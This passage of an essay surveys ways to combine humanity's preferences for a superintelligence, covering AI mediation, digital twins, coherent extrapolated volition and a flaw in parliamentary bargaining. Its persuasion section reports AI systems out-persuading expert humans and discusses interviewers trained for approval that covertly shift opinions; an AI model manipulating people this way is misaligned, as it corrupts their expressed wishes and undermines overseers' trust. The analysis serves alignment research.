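The organisers would also need to know that they were talking to people. Pew Research Center describes how someone could set up five AI accounts, have each fill in 200 online surveys a day at \$1 each, and make \$30,000 a month. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) found that removing bogus respondents generally improves the data but that no single method reliably solves the problem. Pew's own survey panel resists this fraud because each member has one account and earns about \$22 a month. A worldwide process could also give each person one account, but then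 somebody would have to check the identity of everyone on Earth and would know who had said what. The interviews in Park and colleagues' study asked about people's life stories and about arrests in their families. Someone who fears her government has good reason to lie in such an interview or refuse to take part.

Even honest interviews with everyone would produce only eight billion transcripts, and somebody would still have to combine them.

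### Drafting agreements for small groups

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to do some of a human mediator's work. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a political question. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) explains, one language model then drafts group statements, and a reward model predicts how strongly each participant would endorse each draft. The system treats these predictions as votes and uses a voting rule to pick a winner. Participants criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write new drafts. Like a small group talking face to face, it can therefore arrive at options that weren't on anyone's ballot, such as the version of B in which the ASI's powers lapse after ten years.

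In the British experiments, participants preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's about 56% of the time. This is only modestly better than a tie at 50%, and the mediators were members of the public rather than trained facilitators. But the system costs much less than a mediator, and its statements reflected dissenters' views as well as the majority's.

A system that searches for statements people will endorse may find ones with very little content, such as "Respect human dignity", which would probably be widely endorsed. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, warns that language models may write polished reconciliations where people still disagree, or settle on safe abstractions that leave open whose interests must give way. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports an objection by Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should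 be organised to produce consensus. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) offers a partial remedy in which the system can write that a group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another, and the group can then vote or negotiate over what is left. This is a more faithful record, but the remaining disagreement may be the one an ASI most needs to resolve.

Participants also have to know something about the question. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), the Habermas Machine only looks for common ground among people who are already informed, and doesn't inform them itself. Few people are well informed about what an ASI could do.

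If eight billion people deliberated in groups of five, and each group wrote one statement, there would be 1.6 billion statements. A model could merge these, but people would have to keep reading and criticising the merged statements to check that they still expressed what people meant. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that human attention is now what limits this kind of deliberation, because AI speeds up the mediator's work but doesn't reduce the participants' work.

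### Summarising a crowd

One way to save people's attention is to give them a short list of statements that covers the main views. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) sets out a method for this with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose 100 people each write down what they think, and the organisers want five statements that each represent 20 people. A language model estimates how well any given statement represents any given person, and writes new statements to suit a chosen group.

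The model first looks for a statement that its 20th-keenest supporter likes as much as possible. The organisers assign that statement to its 20 keenest supporters, then repeat the process with the remaining 80 people until everyone has a statement.

If the model does both jobs perfectly, the list has a property called balanced justified representation, which means that no 20 people all rate some other statement at, say, 7 or above while each rates her own assigned statement below 7. To see why, suppose there were 20 such people, and consider the round in which the first of them received her statement. All 20 were still available, so the model could have chosen the statement they all rate at 7 or above. It would have chosen a different one only if that statement's 20 keenest supporters all rated it at 7 or above too. So the first person must rate her own statement at 7 or above, which contradicts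 the assumption.

The researchers tried this with 100 people's written opinions about how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. They produced five statements, and 93 of the 100 participants said the list represented them mostly or perfectly.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the model's estimates are, and a follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), works out guarantees that account for errors in them. The model also has to read the opinions of everyone it is writing for. At 300 tokens each, eight billion opinions would make a prompt of 2.4 trillion tokens. The organisers could use a random sample, but small groups would then be hard to detect, as they are in any survey. With a list of five statements, the guarantee doesn't cover a group smaller than a fifth of the population. A community of eight million among those eight billion people would need a list of 1,000 statements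 to be sure of one.

The five statements may also contradict each other, which makes for an honest summary but doesn't give an ASI one goal to follow.

Democratic Fine-Tuning, an OpenAI-funded project, goes further and tries to find out which views people consider wisest. A chatbot describes a difficult situation, such as a user asking for advice about an abortion, and asks the participant what an AI should pay attention to when it replies. It keeps asking until it can write a "values card", a short description of what the participant thinks matters there. Participants then compare pairs of cards and judge whether someone who moved from one to the other would have become wiser. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) calls the result a moral graph. Each link records a situation and two cards, the second of which people consider wiser than the first.

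In a trial with 500 Americans, Republicans and Democrats came to agree on values for answering the question about abortion, while still disagreeing about abortion itself. About 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. This is some of the best evidence so far on whether people can accept such a process when their own values don't win.

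But the losers weren't giving up much, because people who disagree about abortion can support the same chatbot far more easily than the same law. Participants said the cards captured what they cared about better than their own earlier answers had. The chatbot may have helped them understand themselves, or it may have written something more attractive than what they believed.

### Standing in for people

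AI representatives could deliberate for people who don't have time to, an approach *Habermolt* explores. An ASI would also face questions that no interview covered. It could predict each person's answers using a model of that person, which researchers often call a digital twin.

In 2024, Park and colleagues gave a language model each participant's interview and asked it to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, as that person would. They reported an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is relative to how accurately people reproduced their own answers when they repeated the survey two weeks later, though many people took it to mean that the model got 85% of the answers right. On the same scale, a model given only people's demographics (age, sex, race and so on) scored about 70%.

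Park and colleagues have since repeated the analysis with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and now report the raw figures:

| Method of prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Give everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

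A model given only people's demographics predicted their answers barely better than one that predicted the same answer for everybody. Adding a two-hour interview with each person clearly improved the predictions, but it didn't help the model predict what people would do in games with real money. Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations, though they collected the data before founding it.

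Critical tests have found weaker results. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used twins built from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that these twins were right 71.7% of the time on an earlier test, nearly 88% of the human retest figure. Peng and colleagues then invited the same people to join 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. They scored accuracy by how close a twin's answer came to the person's on the response scale. The twins scored 74.8%, twins built from demographics alone scored 74.6%, and random answers scored 62.9%. The correlation between twins' and people's answers averaged only 0.20, so the twins were poor at predicting who would give higher answers than others. Switching to other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't fix this.

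Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports a test on nearly 300 questions from Pew's own polls. Pew used Claude Opus 4.6 to simulate each respondent, and the simulated results differed from the real ones by 12 percentage points on average. In a smaller comparison of models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made Americans look more extreme than they are, while Claude made them look more moderate.

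Newer systems may do better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes one that predicts how whole groups answer, without interviewing anyone. On opinion surveys, about 6% of its simulated answers would have to change to match the real results, and it got the direction of differences between groups right in 84% of cases. But it had seen surveys from the same families in training.

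### Who gets the errors?

Peng and colleagues found that twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education, or political views that weren't moderate. In Pew's test, the average error was 15 points for Black adults and 12.5 for white adults, and 16 for Republicans and 14 for Democrats. Errors always look larger for small groups, because the real survey has fewer of their members to compare with, but that can't explain the larger error for Republicans.

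Richer information seems to help with some of this. In Park and colleagues' new analysis, the gap in accuracy between education groups fell from 6.9 points when the models had only demographics to 2.7 when they had interviews and surveys. The remaining gap was no larger than the difference in how consistently the groups themselves answered.

Language models represent people worst when those people disagree with their own group. Based on Pew's twins, 86% of Democrats would think billionaires are bad for the country, but the real figure was 45%. The twins therefore misrepresented at least 41% of Democrats on this question. A faithful process would especially need to interview people whose opinions don't match their demographics.

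Errors also grow when the question is new. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) shows that its twins' answers put approval of President Trump at 46% in both January and April 2026, while the real figure fell from 37% to 34%. Their answers also put the share of people who had heard a lot about data centres at 3%, compared with 25% of Americans. Peng and colleagues tested whether twins reproduce people's tendency to keep whichever option has already been selected for them. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a famous experiment but not in a new one designed to test the same thing, probably because they had learned the famous result from their training data rather than from anything about the people they represented.

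An ASI would ask people about much stranger things than data centres, such as whether to create new kinds of minds. Researchers can check a twin's answer only by asking the real person the same question, and if she has never thought about it, she has no answer yet. She would form one by thinking and talking about it, and two sensible conversations might lead her to different answers.

### How accurate twins can choose wrongly

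Suppose 52 people out of 100 prefer A and 48 prefer B. If a set of twins gets everyone right except ten supporters of A, whom it counts as supporters of B, it is 90% accurate, but B wins by 58 to 42. A much worse set that gets 30% of answers wrong at random would show 50.8% for A in a population of millions with the same split, so A would still win. The danger is errors that lean the same way, as when the wording of a survey question pushes people toward one answer. Twins often share such errors because one language model produces them all. Peng and colleagues calculate that their twins estimated a population's average answer about as well as asking ten real people would. By the same calculation, Park and colleagues' best simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as asking 40.

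Twins can also miss minority views even when they get the majority right. Among Pew's twins, 62% supported legal abortion, close to the true 60%, but none said abortion should be illegal in all cases, which is the view of 11% of Americans. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which 98% of twins thought China gains more than the United States from trade between them, 56 points above the real share.

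This matters a lot when a few people care more than the rest. If a project would leave 90 people 1 unit better off and 10 people 20 units worse off, the total is −110. If every person's twin predicted a gain of 1 unit, the twins would be right about 90% of the people, but their total would be +100.

Language models can also overstate how closely people's opinions follow their political ideology. In Park and colleagues' data, the average correlation between people's attitudes and their ideology was 0.26. It was 0.57 among AI twins given only demographics, and 0.38 among those given interviews and surveys. AI representatives built this way would be more partisan than the people they represented, and might reject compromises that those people would have accepted.

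### When the interviewer can persuade

Real interviews avoid these errors, but they bring in an interviewer who may change people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first posted in June, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A later experiment used professional canvassers. The table compares the results with those of people who had chatted about something unrelated:

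| Human persuaders | Points moved by the humans | AI's extra points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average by more than chance would explain. In the last experiment, the AI raised donations to a children's charity by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised them by about 7 pence.

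These systems had instructions to persuade, and an honest interviewer wouldn't. But whoever runs the interviews could add such an instruction without most participants ever knowing. Training could also produce persuasion that nobody intended. If developers train an interviewer to write summaries that people approve of, or a mediator to reach agreement, changing people's minds may be the easiest way to score well. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. If a proposal started with 45% support and the AI converted 48% of its opponents, support would rise to about 71%, provided no supporters switched sides. The transcripts would show a large majority in favour, in people's own words, even though the interviewer had created much of that support.

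Timing makes this worse because the AI's effect on people's opinions can fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned many of the same people again five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. An ASI that took its goals from the interviews might permanently hold people to opinions that most of them would have dropped by the following year.

Labeling AI-written messages doesn't look like a promising safeguard. Hackenburg and colleagues note that research so far hasn't found messages to be less persuasive when people know that an AI wrote them. We also can't rely on people to notice when an interviewer misleads them, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no connection with whether people felt that their partner had made things up.

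Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies works better. It normally wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. This is good evidence for limiting how much an interviewer may say. However, the limited AI still moved people by about 10 points, as much as the best humans did.

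Because the effect shrinks over time, another safeguard would be to ask people six months after the interview whether they still agree with the summary. Organisers could also randomly assign people to interviewers built by different companies, or to a plain questionnaire, and compare the results. If one interviewer's participants ended up several points more favourable to some proposal, the organisers would know that something was steering them. Nobody seems to have tested either idea in a process that decided anything important. Both also have limits. Comparing interviewers can't reveal a slant they all share, and if people no longer agree with their summary after six months, organisers can't tell whether the manipulation has worn off or they have forgotten something true.

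The safest interviewer would ask questions without supplying any information. But it would record what people want before they know what an ASI could do, and many of them would want something else if they knew. The organisers could give everyone the same written briefing, prepared by experts who disagree, as deliberative polls do. I think this is the best available option, because outsiders can read and criticise a single briefing, which they can't do with eight billion private conversations. But some people will still have questions after reading it, and any person or model that answers them can influence what they want.

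## How would a superintelligence work out what humanity wants?

Even after reading the same careful briefing, people would have to guess at much of what an ASI could do. An ASI might instead predict what they would want if they knew what it could do. In most proposals for this, people specify a process and the ASI runs it. Ruthenis goes further and suggests that if humanity can't find a faithful way to combine its preferences, it could ask an ASI to design one.

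An ASI that perfectly runs a process it is given will also carry out every mistake in that process. If the ASI designs the process instead, somebody has to supply a standard for telling good designs from bad ones. The best-known proposal combines parts of both approaches by giving the ASI a process whose result can change the process itself.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) uses this example to distinguish Fred's decision, box A, from his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposes that an ASI use detailed models of the minds of everyone alive to work out their volitions, then act where those volitions agree. He calls this coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

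The extrapolation changes people in four ways. First, they know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes. Second, they think faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a far simpler way after another week's thought, and the ASI should take that simpler way into account now.

Third, people become more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. The ASI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. Fred also sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if he hated Steve less, his own plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. Finally, people grow up further together. The ASI has to predict how they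 would influence each other over the years, because nobody forms their values alone.

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures to judge how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolation is. If Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and nothing the ASI knows can make the prediction more certain, his volition about bananas is spread out. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present-day person. Fred would accept the point about box B at once, so the distance is short. The murder case is a medium distance, because he would need long education and argument before he agreed. At a long distance, he would find his own volition incomprehensible.

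Yudkowsky thinks people helping a friend should stay close to what the friend already wants. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. Yudkowsky allows an ASI to go further because it could predict far better. But this weakens the fifth condition of faithfulness, that losers who understand the process can accept the result, because a person might well lose to a future version of himself whose reasons he can't follow.

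### Agreement, strength and silence

Under CEV, agreement counts for more when more people share it, when they feel strongly and when their views are settled, and for less when others oppose it. Yudkowsky says that a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. He gives no formula, so the ASI would need a way to compare the strength of different people's preferences, which Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply.

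The rules also make it easier to stop something than to start it. Spread, muddle and distance should all weaken the case for starting something faster than the case for stopping it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

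Before he had finished the essay, Yudkowsky changed his mind about building these rules into the starting design, because a rule that requires compromise is very hard to remove if people have to compromise on removing it. He came to see CEV as only the first step, used to find out what process humanity would want. Depending on the answer, CEV could then be replaced with a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. The ASI would thus help to redesign a process that people had originally specified.

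Where the extrapolations disagree, CEV is supposed to leave people's options open. If the extrapolations are too chaotic everywhere, the AI should stop safely and call a programmer rather than guess. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may want nothing in particular. He would let the programmers try a few other definitions of "want", but no more than about three, because each extra attempt gives them another chance to choose an answer they like. Picking one of three gives them $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits of influence over the future.

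A process that acts only on agreement, as Community Notes does, favours whoever wants the least change, and of the three groups that is the C group. Extrapolation might prevent this by removing the disagreement. If the C group dislikes careful improvements only because it fears a permanent committee, better information could change its ranking. But if the groups really want different things, doing nothing is still a decision in the C group's favour.

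CEV also doesn't guarantee anyone's rights. Yudkowsky says that if 80% of extrapolated humanity were selfish, they could vote to exclude the other 20%, and he calls this a real possibility. He refuses to prevent it with a bill of rights, because the programmer who wrote one would be imposing his own morality on everyone else. He expected to get at least three rights wrong if he wrote down ten.

### A job for the second AI

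*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives a slightly different list of changes. People would know what the AI knows, consider all the arguments, and understand and control themselves better, but they would no longer have to grow up further together. The article also reserves CEV for a project's second AI. The first should probably carry out a limited task that gets humanity out of immediate danger.

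According to Arbital, developers are unlikely to get CEV right in the first AI smarter than humans. CEV is an open-ended mission, and an AI that acts on its own across the whole world can go wrong in more ways than one with a single job. The instructions are also full of phrases such as "know more", which an AI could easily misread. The AI would first have to learn to understand what people mean, and CEV would then depend on that ability working perfectly.

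If CEV comes second, its main use today is to give people something they can agree on in advance. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure, or with one halfway between. But both could accept an AI that weighs the evidence, since each expects the evidence to support his figure. Similarly, rivals who would fight over an ASI's goals might all accept a process that treats everyone's extrapolated wishes equally, though their agreement might not last once it produces an answer.

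Arbital's case for extrapolating exactly the people now alive rests on the same idea. Unlike the dead, they could object if a project left them out, and "everyone alive" is a simple cutoff. If most people, once extrapolated, wanted to include the dead or other mammals, they could do so later. Including animals from the start might commit humanity to something it would regret, since nobody knows what an animal such as a wasp would want if extrapolated.

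A reader's comment under the article questions the assumption that everyone should get equal weight. In the comment's example, Carol, who is rich, might propose weighting people by their present influence, Dennis might want to include everyone who ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, might want votes for future generations. If the aim is to avoid a fight, the natural approach would be to give each person just enough influence that they gain nothing by fighting, which would give the powerful more than an equal share. This is a strong objection because CEV's defenders tend to treat fairness and avoiding conflict as the same goal. Equal weights treat people alike, but the people who lose most from them are also the most able to wreck the agreement.

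### Do preferences converge as they become more abstract?

CEV is only useful if people's extrapolated preferences agree on something important. Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect this. Many disagreements rest on factual errors or on impulses people would rather not have. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, because the two sides in a conflict want opposite things, whereas people who wish everyone well want compatible things.

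Ruthenis suggests, more generally, that most people's preferences may turn into the same utility function, over something like human flourishing, if we move up from particular wants to the level of philosophy and the fate of the world. He makes an exception for sadists and people who want to kill everyone. To see how moving up a level could help, suppose one person loves pizza and hates seafood so much that knowing it exists offends her, and another loves seafood and feels the same about pizza. Each one's perfect world would be unbearable for the other, but both could be happy enough in a world where everyone eats food they like and never encounters the food they hate. One level up from particular dishes, they both want tasty food.

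He supports this with a counting argument. A more abstract description of the world contains fewer things, and those things can be in fewer states. For example, there are fewer countries than people, and fewer moods than arrangements of the atoms in a brain. So when we translate many detailed preferences into a more abstract description, some that used to conflict must become the same.

A commenter objected that people who agree on general values disagree again when those values have to be turned into specific choices. People can agree that they want good food and still disagree about what to cook, and an ASI has to make specific choices. In the extreme case, we could describe the world with only two states, "good" and "bad", and everyone would agree that it should be good, but an ASI couldn't use that agreement to decide what to do.

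Ruthenis replied that "good" and "bad" aren't the kind of abstraction he means. He relies on the natural abstractions hypothesis, which holds that high-level concepts reflect real structure in the world, so that different minds tend to find the same ones. If we had a list of particles that happened to form two stars orbiting each other, we could discover the two stars in the data whatever our values were. He gave a small model to show how people could agree at this level. The world can be in any of six detailed states, *a* to *f*. The first three share one high-level state, and the last three share another:

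| Detailed state | High-level state | First person's ranking | Second person's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | X | 1st | 3rd |
| *b* | X | 2nd | 2nd |
| *c* | X | 3rd | 1st |
| *d*, *e*, *f* | Y | last | last |

Both people prefer X to Y, and Ruthenis says that both would be happy enough with any state in X, even one drawn at random. A commenter asked him to imagine that the second person is a flatworm and that *c*, one of the states in X, is its ideal world, which the commenter would not be happy enough with. Ruthenis replied that *c* would still be much better than *d*, *e* or *f*, and that the commenter resists it because a flatworm has little bargaining power. A more detailed model would also allow better deals, such as leaving the flatworm's cubic mile alone and giving everyone else the rest.

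The commenter's argument is stronger. Natural abstractions might ensure that two people share the concept of food, but they don't ensure that either person cares about food in general more than about pizza. Agreement on X also rules out only half the states in the table, and everything the two people disagree about is in the remaining half. "Human flourishing" might turn out to be like "respect human dignity", a phrase people support for conflicting reasons.

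Still, an agreement to avoid *d*, *e* and *f* would be very valuable if those states include extinction. Ruthenis describes the ASI he has in mind as a sort of safety net that limits how bad things can get while letting people and societies keep changing. Similarly, Arbital's version of CEV would stop an AI from turning everyone into paperclips, which nearly everybody would oppose, but would let people choose their own pizza toppings.

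The same exchange raised the idea of giving everyone a safe garden of their own. Yudkowsky considered granting each person a separate wish like this but decided against starting there. If everyone's extrapolation takes part in one decision, they can choose to split the world into private domains, but once an ASI has split it, they can't decide together to reunite it. He also worried that an infant's volition, extrapolated by itself, might not include growing into an adult.

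### Reflection without a fixed end

Ruthenis also describes a method for reducing one person's messy preferences to a single abstract goal. The ASI can simplify the preferences in any way that doesn't change which action the person would choose if she had enough time to think. For example, if two preferences conflict, it can look for a simpler one that leads to the same actions as the two combined.

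Meta-preferences undermine this method. Suppose a man wants to be good but would also get a thrill from stealing. The method would keep the thrill but apply it only where stealing did no harm, whereas he might prefer to get rid of it. Another person might refuse, on principle, to let her taste for pizza influence humanity's future, and a third might refuse to convert lives into money. Each has a view about how the ASI should carry out the simplification, and these views can take any form. Armstrong lets such preferences reweight the others, but he has to decide by how much. Ruthenis worries that there may be no shortcut, and that the only way to find out what a person would conclude is to simulate her whole mind and let her think.

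He adds that the result would depend on what the simulated person experiences and in what order. If Alice first hears a persuasive argument that freedom matters most, she may judge later arguments for reducing suffering by how much freedom that would take away. If she hears about suffering first, she may do the reverse. Both versions of her could be equally careful and sincere. Even 20 arguments can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways ($20! \approx 2.4 \times 10^{18}$), so an ASI that chose one order would be choosing one of a huge number of possible Alices.

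Yudkowsky would count this as spread. The ASI would try many orders and act only on conclusions that nearly all the Alices reach. Another approach lets different versions of the same person vote and trade with each other, which makes her inner disagreement another aggregation problem. Both methods become less useful the more the order matters, and nobody knows how much it matters over decades of reflection. The persuasion experiments cover much shorter periods and aren't reassuring, since most of the AI's effect on people's views had faded some months later. An extrapolation that stopped after one day would therefore give a different answer from one that ran for a year, so someone has to choose when to stop.

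Simulating whole minds also creates a moral problem. A detailed enough simulation may be a person, so simulating each of the eight billion people alive could create eight billion more, perhaps many times over, and end their lives once the ASI had its answer. Yudkowsky hoped to avoid this by predicting the population without predicting each individual. For example, an ASI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something without knowing what Fred thinks. But he admitted that forbidding conscious simulations could bias the result, most obviously on the question of which simulations count as conscious. If Ruthenis is right that meta-preferences rule out shortcuts, Yudkowsky's approach may not work.

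### A parliament of delegates

If extrapolated people still disagree, they could bargain. Arbital suggests a version of the parliamentary model, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. In Arbital's version, each person would get a simulated delegate, and the delegates would negotiate and vote on what the superintelligence should do.

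The delegates must act as though a random draw will decide each vote, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, although the most popular option actually wins. This pretence protects minorities, because without it a 51% majority could ignore everyone else. If 5% of delegates care intensely about animals, the others will treat those votes as a 5% chance of losing on every issue, and will make concessions to remove it. The animal advocates can then give up their votes on everything else in return for support on the one issue they care about. According to Arbital, people who care strongly about animals would probably win under this system, since few others would gain much from hurting them.

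Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed that the same protection works for people who want others to suffer. He imagines a small group of fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment possible. Suppose they make up 1% of the population, and people value three outcomes like this (the numbers are invented):

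| Outcome | Each heretic | Each fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| Good future | 1 | 0 |
| Lesser punishment | −9,000 | 50 |
| Maximum punishment | −1,000,000 | 100 |

If there is no deal, the fanatics' delegates vote for maximum punishment and everyone else's vote for the good future. Under the pretence of a random draw, a heretic then expects

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1{,}000{,}000) \approx -9{,}999$$

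and a fanatic expects 1. Both do better if everybody votes for the lesser punishment, so a parliament in which 99% of people want a good future votes unanimously to have them tortured. The heretics can't make a similar threat in return, because they have no wish to torture anyone and their delegates represent them faithfully.

Even one fanatic among eight billion people would have the same power if the maximum punishment were bad enough, and an ASI could think of something very bad. Methods other than parliaments can have this weakness too. Suppose we put everyone's preferences on a scale from 0 to 1 and add up the scores. A heretic's score for the lesser punishment is 0.991, almost as high as for the good future, because both are so far from the worst case. The good future still has the highest total, but if the maximum punishment were twice as bad, the lesser punishment would have the highest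 total instead.

Yudkowsky conceded the point in a note added to Arbital in 2023. In his example, 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else that is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. A random draw then has a slightly negative expected value for the other 99% ($0.99 - 1 = -0.01$), so they would hand over every resource in the world in exchange for not being harmed. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot this problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV. The article had described the parliament with this flaw since 2016.

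### Repairs

One way to repair the parliament is to change the fallback to the world as it would be without the ASI, and to allow the ASI to do only what leaves nobody worse off than in that world, by their own standards. Cederborg replies that there may be no such action. Suppose Bob believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish Dave, and would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty. Dave doesn't want to be punished. Any ASI then makes one of them worse off, so two such people among eight billion are enough to rule out every action.

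In a 2025 discussion, a commenter was more hopeful and imagined ten people with a machine that can make 20 cakes. Nine of them want cake and no torture. The tenth wants cake, wants the others tortured and dislikes it when they get cake. If he gets 11 cakes and they get one each, he gains $11 - 9 = 2$ and they each gain 1, so everybody gains and nobody is tortured. The commenter thought that extrapolation might also change Bob's mind, or that the delegates might choose an AI that was unable to punish anyone. He or she put the chance that no acceptable action exists at about 20%. Cederborg answered that Bob wouldn't accept cake in exchange, because he judges an AI by whether it does its duty. This is Buchanan and Tullock's holdout problem again, and it seems optimistic to expect that none of eight billion people is like Bob.

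Cederborg prefers to limit which preferences count. Under his rule, the ASI counts a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of counting it. This resembles the idea of ignoring nosy preferences about private matters. It seems the most promising of the repairs, because it stops the fanatics from threatening Steve without giving everyone a veto over everything. The rule still needs a definition of well-being, because a fanatic might sincerely believe that punishment saves Steve's soul. It also protects only people who exist when the ASI starts, so it would not stop someone from creating new minds in order to hurt them, unless those minds counted too.

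Arbital describes another safeguard, against a selfish majority. The ASI first extrapolates what everyone would want. It then extrapolates only the people who contributed to the project, and lets this smaller group accept or reject the first result as a whole, but not edit it. If they reject it, the ASI repeats the extrapolation for everyone, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated minds that would ignore everyone else if they had the power to. If the contributors also reject this result, the ASI shuts down.

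Leaving out the unilateral parts is somewhat fair, since people who would willingly exclude others have little reason to object to being excluded. It would remove many fanatics, though perhaps not one who cares about heretics' souls. But the check gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has, which breaks the condition of equal treatment. A veto is still easier to defend than letting them choose the goals.

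### Reflection by living people, or by one person with unlimited time

In *Extended Interview with Zhukeepa on Religion*, the writer zhukeepa tells Ben Pace that he hopes for a "preference synthesizer". Ideally, this would be a magic box that takes in people who disagree about how to govern their society, works out a synthesis of their preferences, and explains it to each of them in terms they find agreeable. He expects this to happen gradually, through something like an honest dialogue between people with different worldviews.

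The main attraction is that living people do the reflecting. They can reject a step that makes no sense to them, so the distance stays short, and nobody has to simulate their minds. Yudkowsky instead wanted a CEV that "will shut up and help". He thought it would hurt people if CEV argued with them or even showed them its reasoning, because they ought to work out their own philosophies.

Each has identified a real danger. If a machine must explain its synthesis in a way everyone finds agreeable, it may learn to use its explanations to change people's minds, as an AI interviewer might. Withholding explanations would prevent this, but it would also give the losers no reason to accept the result. Zhukeepa describes what the synthesizer should achieve, but it isn't yet a design. The nearest existing thing may be the Habermas Machine, which serves only small groups.

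Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, took almost the opposite approach in 2012 and tried to define a goal with mathematical precision. His definition starts with a large amount of data about one person's brain or behaviour. It then weights every program that could have produced those data, roughly halving the weight for each additional bit of length, so that shorter programs count for more. These programs stand in for the person because they predict how she would respond to new situations.

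Next, the definition places this mathematical person in an imaginary room with a computer of unlimited power. She can think for as long as she likes, run experiments, and create simulated colleagues to argue with. At the end, she writes down a utility function. The AI's goal is to maximise whatever function she would write.

No computer could run this, but the AI only needs to estimate the answer, much as a mathematician can be confident about a number without calculating every digit. It could be fairly sure from the start that she wouldn't want everyone dead, and keep its options open about the rest. Christiano did not claim that this was an adequate way to control an AI. A short program might match all the data but still behave very differently from the person, and a woman alone with unlimited power might go mad or build something that took over the room.

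The definition's result depends heavily on whom the designers choose. If they use one person, the rest of humanity relies on her to consult them fairly. If they use eight billion people in separate rooms, they have to combine eight billion utility functions. If they put everyone in the same room, those people need a way to reach decisions, though they would have unlimited time to find one. The definition also gives a single answer even where slightly different starting conditions would have led to another, so it doesn't show the spread of possible answers, which CEV is meant to measure.

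### Asking the ASI for a design

All of these processes have flaws that their inventors or critics found by ordinary thinking, which is some reason to want a better thinker. An ASI might have spotted the trouble with the parliament in seconds. It could search for voting rules that suit the disagreements people actually have, or look for ways people could exploit a rule before anyone relied on it.

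Cederborg doubts that this solves the problem. He argues that asking an AI which process to use is like asking it what goal it should have. A machine built to make paperclips won't discover that it should have a different goal, however intelligent it is, and an ASI that doesn't know what makes a process bad won't object to a terrible one. If it gives an answer, either its designers have already told it how to judge, or it has settled on a standard that nobody chose. Baum similarly argued that designers can't simply let the AI figure it out.

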